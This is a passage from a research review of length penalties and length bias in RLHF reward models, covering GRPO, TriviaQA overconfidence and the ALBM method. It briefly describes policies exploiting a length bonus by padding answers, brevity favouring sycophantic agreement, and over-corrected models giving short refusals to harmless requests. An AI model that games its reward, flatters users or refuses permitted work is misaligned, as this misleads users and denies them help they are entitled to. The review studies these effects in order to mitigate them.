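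| | Before training | No penalty | 4 per 100 tokens | 8 per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |

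With a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens, answers became a sixth shorter and TriviaQA accuracy fell by more than a quarter. Accuracy and confidence did not change in training without a penalty, so the penalty caused the decline. The wide interval suggests that the decline was much larger for some seeds than for others.

One possible explanation is that the policy has learned to stop early, so it may commit to an answer before it has worked toward one. This would not show up on MMLU, where a single letter is enough. But the TriviaQA format also calls for very little text, so there can't have been much explanation to cut. The paper reports response lengths only for ordinary requests, so the question remains open.

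Lamparth and colleagues favour an explanation based on hedging. Phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" add tokens, so a length penalty lowers the reward for answers that use them, and reward models already score such answers lower. Fein and colleagues found that this same reward model scored the correct answer above a wrong one 27 percentage points less often, on average, when the correct answer opened with such a phrase.

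Lost hedging fits the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy, because deleting a hedge doesn't make a right answer wrong. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, and 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy. Both effects may have occurred together, for instance if the policy learned to commit to an answer immediately and sound certain. Nobody counted hedges or refusals in the outputs, or tested whether the penalized reward favoured confidence more strongly. Length penalties also don't consistently cause overconfidence, since Miao and colleagues' penalized PPO runs drifted towards excessive caution.

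The penalty in this run also had little to correct. Without a penalty, GRPO lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, although the 256-token limit left little room for more. The stronger penalty pushed answers 22 tokens below their starting length. Neither penalty improved TriviaQA accuracy, and there is no sign that a smaller coefficient would have. However, the paper tested only two coefficients, which is a very coarse sweep, and it doesn't report whether judges preferred the shorter answers on ordinary requests. It also covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

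### Reward models that already favour short answers

The reward model in that run is one of the newer ones that penalized padding in Fein and colleagues' mathematics test. The table shows how often each reward model scored a correct solution above a short wrong one, both when the correct solution was concise and when it was padded.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution |
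|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Llama-RM-RB2 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for verbosity. Llama-RM-RB2 lost 25 points when the correct solution contained padding, which left it only slightly better than chance.

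Adding a length penalty out of habit makes this error worse. The padded correct solutions were 293 words, or roughly 1,600 characters, longer than the wrong ones, so the 0.001-per-character penalty from *RLHF Workflow* would lower their scores by another 1.6 points relative to the wrong ones. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, Llama-RM-RB2 scores good answers only 2.8 points above bad ones on average, so many more correct solutions would probably score below wrong ones. The same penalty would do less damage with Skywork-Qwen3-8B, whose average gap is 10.7 points. With DeBERTa, however, a penalty would move the scores in the right direction.

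A developer who looks only at the pooled rank correlation between score and length can miss the problem. On RewardBench 2, this correlation was positive for all five models, including 0.37 for Llama-RM-RB2, so the developer would add a length penalty.

In the mathematics test, a language model wrote the padded versions, and reward models may have given some of them lower scores for clumsy writing rather than length. The bias can also differ between tasks. In the GR³ experiments, training Qwen3-8B with GRPO against Skywork-Llama-8B doubled the length of its chat answers, even though that reward model penalizes padded mathematics. The same length penalty could therefore help with chat but harm mathematics.

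### Letting the request decide how much length counts

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that no uniform correction can be right, because people want different amounts of detail for different requests. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old may want a long answer, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct one.

Their method, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation (ALBM), retrains the reward model instead of correcting its output. It gives the model three small output layers, or heads, and combines them as

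r(x, y) = q(x, y) + w(x) · ℓ(x, y)

The quality head q and the length head ℓ both learn from the preference pairs. Extra loss terms push the correlation between q and length towards zero, raise the correlation between ℓ and length, and keep the weights of the two heads orthogonal. The third head reads only the prompt and sets w(x), the weight given to length.

Suppose a short answer has q = 1.3 and ℓ = 0.5, and a long one has q = 1.0 and ℓ = 1.5. If w(x) is 0.1, the short answer wins 1.35 to 1.15. If w(x) is 0.8, the long one wins 2.2 to 1.7.

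Bu and colleagues tested this on WebGPT with Vicuna-7B. They compared ALBM with an ordinary reward model, another trained on length-balanced pairs, and *ODIN*, which uses only the quality head. The table also gives results for the policies trained with PPO on each reward model. GPT-4o compared each policy with the one trained on the ordinary reward model, and the remaining comparisons were ties. The SFT model's answers averaged 198 tokens.

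| | Reward model accuracy | Errors when people preferred the longer answer | Errors when they preferred the shorter | Policy's answer length | Wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 | |
| Balanced pairs | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 | 25% to 45% |
| *ODIN* | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 | 28% to 31% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 | 37% to 28% |

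Bu and colleagues interpret the rise in errors from 19.5% to about 45% as over-correction, but part of it follows from how they define "length-sensitive" pairs, which are those where people preferred the longer answer. Any method that weakens a preference for length will make more errors on those pairs and fewer on the rest. The drop in overall accuracy is better evidence that the corrections discarded something useful, but accuracy is measured against the labellers' choices, which may themselves be biased towards length.

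The policy results support adaptation more directly. On the pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer, ALBM and *ODIN* each beat the ordinary policy by eight percentage points (wins minus losses). On the other pairs, ALBM beat it by 10 points and *ODIN* lost to it by 14. A judge that favours length could have helped ALBM against *ODIN*, whose answers were shorter, but not against the ordinary policy, whose answers were longer.

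ALBM was not always more accurate than an ordinary reward model. On StackExchange data, and on WebGPT with two other base models, it was 0.3 to 1.7 points less accurate, though still at least three points more accurate than *ODIN*.

One objection to ALBM is that it restores a length reward that the policy can exploit. *ODIN* discards its length head during reinforcement learning for this reason. Once the prompt is fixed, w(x) is a constant, and if it is positive, the policy can increase its reward by writing longer answers. The prompt head does not take the answer as input, so w(x) is the same for useful text and padding. A prompt from a cook in La Paz might get a high w(x), but an offer of further help could then add as much to the length term as the remark about altitude.

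Even a small length bonus can matter under a weak KL penalty. Bu and colleagues used β = 0.007. If the length term added only 0.02 points per 100 tokens, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of an answer 100 tokens longer by e^(0.02/0.007), or about 17. In their experiment, ALBM's answers were 30 tokens longer than the SFT model's, about half the increase with the ordinary reward model. They compared the policies at a single training step, so it isn't clear whether the growth had stopped. A length term that levelled off at a target would limit the exploit, but someone would have to choose that target for each kind of request.

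### Signs of over-correction by type of prompt

Because the right length varies with the request, an average over all prompts can look fine even when results for one group of prompts get worse. The table lists measurements to compare between a corrected run and an uncorrected run with the same settings.

| Type of prompt | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | Accuracy, and how often a short wrong answer outscores a long correct one | Accuracy falls, or short wrong answers win more often |
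| Factual questions | Accuracy in the model's own words, and stated confidence | Accuracy falls while confidence holds or rises |
| Explanations and instructions | Share of a checklist of necessary points that the answer covers | Steps, conditions or warnings go missing |
| Requests for a given length | Length delivered against length requested | Requests for detail get short answers |
| Personal advice | How often the answer sides with the user | Agreement becomes more common |
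| Harmless requests that sound risky | Refusal rate | Short refusals replace answers |

The row on advice reflects a link between brevity and flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for the model and the post, so a length penalty could favour them. In the GRPO run, however, the penalty had no significant effect on how often the model gave in when a user challenged its answer.

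Answers shorter than the SFT model's are a reason to check for over-correction, but they don't prove it. Length-balanced training data made answers much shorter than the SFT model's in both Bu and colleagues' WebGPT experiment and Singhal and colleagues' Stack experiment. The shorter policy lost to ordinary PPO in the WebGPT experiment but beat it in the Stack experiment.
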